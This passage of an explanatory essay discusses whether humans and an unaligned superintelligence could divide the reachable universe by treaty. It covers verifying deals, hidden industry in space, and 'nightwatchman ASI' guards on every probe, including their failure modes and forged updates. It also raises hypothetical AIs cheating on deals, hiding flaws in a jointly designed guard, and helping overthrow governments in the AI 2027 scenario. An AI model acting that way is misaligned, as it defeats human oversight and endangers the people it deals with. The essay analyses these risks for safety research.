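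This works best for many small exchanges, in which neither side has much to gain by cheating once. A promise of galaxies is harder to trust because the AI must behave well for decades before receiving one large reward. By then, different people may be in charge, and the AI may no longer have any way to hurt them. Humans could reduce the problem by giving the AI some of the reward early, for example as computing power or the use of an asteroid, but this would also make an unaligned AI stronger.

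*On owning galaxies* doubts that property rights would survive superintelligence. It argues that many of the goals a superintelligence might have would lead it to wipe out humanity, and that people worrying about how to share galaxies lack imagination. A reply to it defends property rights as one possible outcome if AIs follow their developers' instructions, but agrees that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. A negotiated division of space would be an exception. Humans would keep their property even though one of the AIs was unaligned, because that AI would expect to do worse by taking it.

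An agreement to divide space requires each side to know what the other is doing. Alexander reports an estimate that American and Chinese inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips are relatively easy to track because they come from only a few factories, but nobody can monitor asteroids that way. If 1.5% of all industry in space were hidden and doubled every month while the rest stood still under a treaty, it would match the rest in about six months. Inspections in space would therefore be much easier to set up before anyone had built industry there.

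Once the parties have left for other galaxies, checking on each other becomes harder still. In an example from Forethought, Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to make hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl's mind. From a distance, computers producing pleasure would look about the same as computers running Earl's mind. Even if Earl learned that Andy was cheating, the news would take about two million years to arrive, and Earl would have kept making hedonium the whole time.

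Delay alone need not ruin an agreement between patient traders. If Andy and Earl could trade for 10 billion years, two million years of cheating would be worth only a five-thousandth of the total, and Andy would be foolish to risk the rest for it. The bigger problems are that Earl may never find out about a violation, and that some violations, such as launching probes at someone else's galaxies, can't be reversed. No signal can return from seven eighths of the reachable universe, so news of a promise broken there would never reach Earth.

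### A guard on every probe

If nobody can punish a violation from another galaxy, something on the spot has to prevent it. The space supplement to *AI 2040* briefly suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry a "nightwatchman ASI", an artificial superintelligence that would stop its colony from seizing resources that belonged to others. Forethought developed this idea in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people's rights and does little else.

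In Forethought's sketch, the guard would remain powerful enough to defeat anyone else in its star system. To do this, it might have to watch industry as it grew and check every new superintelligence. It would also:

- stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the guard on board
- block launches that broke rules against wasteful racing
- prevent anyone from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering a disaster that could spread to other systems, such as vacuum decay
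- enforce contracts with distant systems when both parties asked for it, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods

Earl could then trust Andy, because a guard in Andromeda would inspect Andy's computers and make sure they were running copies of Earl.

Forethought does not specify the anti-racing rules. They might limit how much of a star's mass a colony could use for launches, or how many probes it could send to each target. Either rule would be easier to enforce from inside the star system than from another galaxy. A guard that inspected every launch would also prevent the secret overspending that brings such large gains in the two-galaxy game. If it also stopped colonists from claiming anything already owned, they would gain nothing by arriving first.

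*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guard for Earth, possibly as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It assumes that people have basically solved alignment but that superintelligence will arrive only a year or two after AIs that assist them. Building such a guard would give people a chance to see whether it worked before they sent copies to places where nobody could correct them.

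### What could go wrong with the guards

The greatest danger may be that guards given bad rules could enforce them for billions of years and prevent moral progress that nobody has yet imagined. If the rules were too narrow, someone would find a way round them. Forethought proposes letting legitimate authorities update the guards, for example after a vote or when someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe. But anyone who could forge an update would have power over every colony that received it. Updates would also take millions of years to reach other galaxies, and could never reach the most distant ones if people sent them too late.

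A flaw in the guards could be disastrous because the guards would be stronger than everyone around them. If they all shared one design with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 1% chance that every colony was in trouble at once. With ten independent designs, each with the same 1% chance, the chance that all were flawed would be negligible, but there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one was. Several designs would therefore be safer if a bad guard harmed only its own star system, but a single design would be safer if one failure could destroy everything around it, as with vacuum decay.

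Forethought says the guards would need to be 100% reliable, and hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could make this possible. If there were a guard at each of 10²² stars, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of each failing would mean about 10 billion failures.

The guards might also have to monitor every large industrial facility. For some people, this would make the future worse however little the guards interfered. Forethought would limit the guards to preventing the most serious harms and otherwise let each colony govern itself. It would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the guards would stay within those limits.

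To limit surveillance, the guards could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had isolated the galaxies from one another, which Ord estimates would take around 150 billion years. Forethought argues that most lives might come after that, so only a small fraction would be under surveillance. But nobody would then prevent a colony from creating vast amounts of suffering inside its own galaxy.

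### Whether an unaligned AI would accept a guard

An unaligned AI would give up a lot by letting a stronger AI guard watch it forever, but it might still want the guard if it doubted that humans would keep their promises. The AI in the earlier example values an offer of 20% of the reachable universe at only 10%, because it gives humans a 50% chance of keeping their word. If a guard raised its confidence to 95% but imposed rules that made its resources 10% less useful, the offer would be worth about 17%, so the AI would be better off with the guard.

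Whether the AI would accept would depend largely on what it wanted. An AI like DeepCent-2, which wants resources for research, might not mind rules against racing or destroying the universe, and could benefit from both. It might object to a rule against suffering if its research involved simulating minds, and the two sides could disagree about which of those minds suffered. An AI with locust values would refuse, because the guard would stop it from doing the only thing it wanted.

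Both sides would also have to trust the design. The unaligned AI would not accept a guard that humans had built alone, since the guard might contain secret orders to turn on it later. If the unaligned AI helped to build the guard, humans would have the same worry. In *AI 2027*, for example, China's leaders approve an enforcement AI that they think will protect them, but by 2030 the AIs have helped to overthrow them. Humans could safely agree to a joint design only if their aligned AI was better at finding hidden flaws than the unaligned AI was at hiding them.

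The unaligned AI would surely insist that human probes carry the same guards. Humans would have to accept inspections of their industry and limits on what their descendants could do. They would also have to let the guards protect the AI's galaxies, even if later generations thought the deal had been a terrible mistake. And they would lose the threat that had helped them get the deal, because the guards would stop them from contesting or despoiling the AI's share.

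Both sides would therefore have good reason to examine the design carefully before anyone launched. A century of checking would lose them about 300 galaxies, almost nothing to a patient AI or to patient humans. But if the unaligned AI expected aligned AI to become much stronger during that century, it might worry that humans would no longer need a deal by then.
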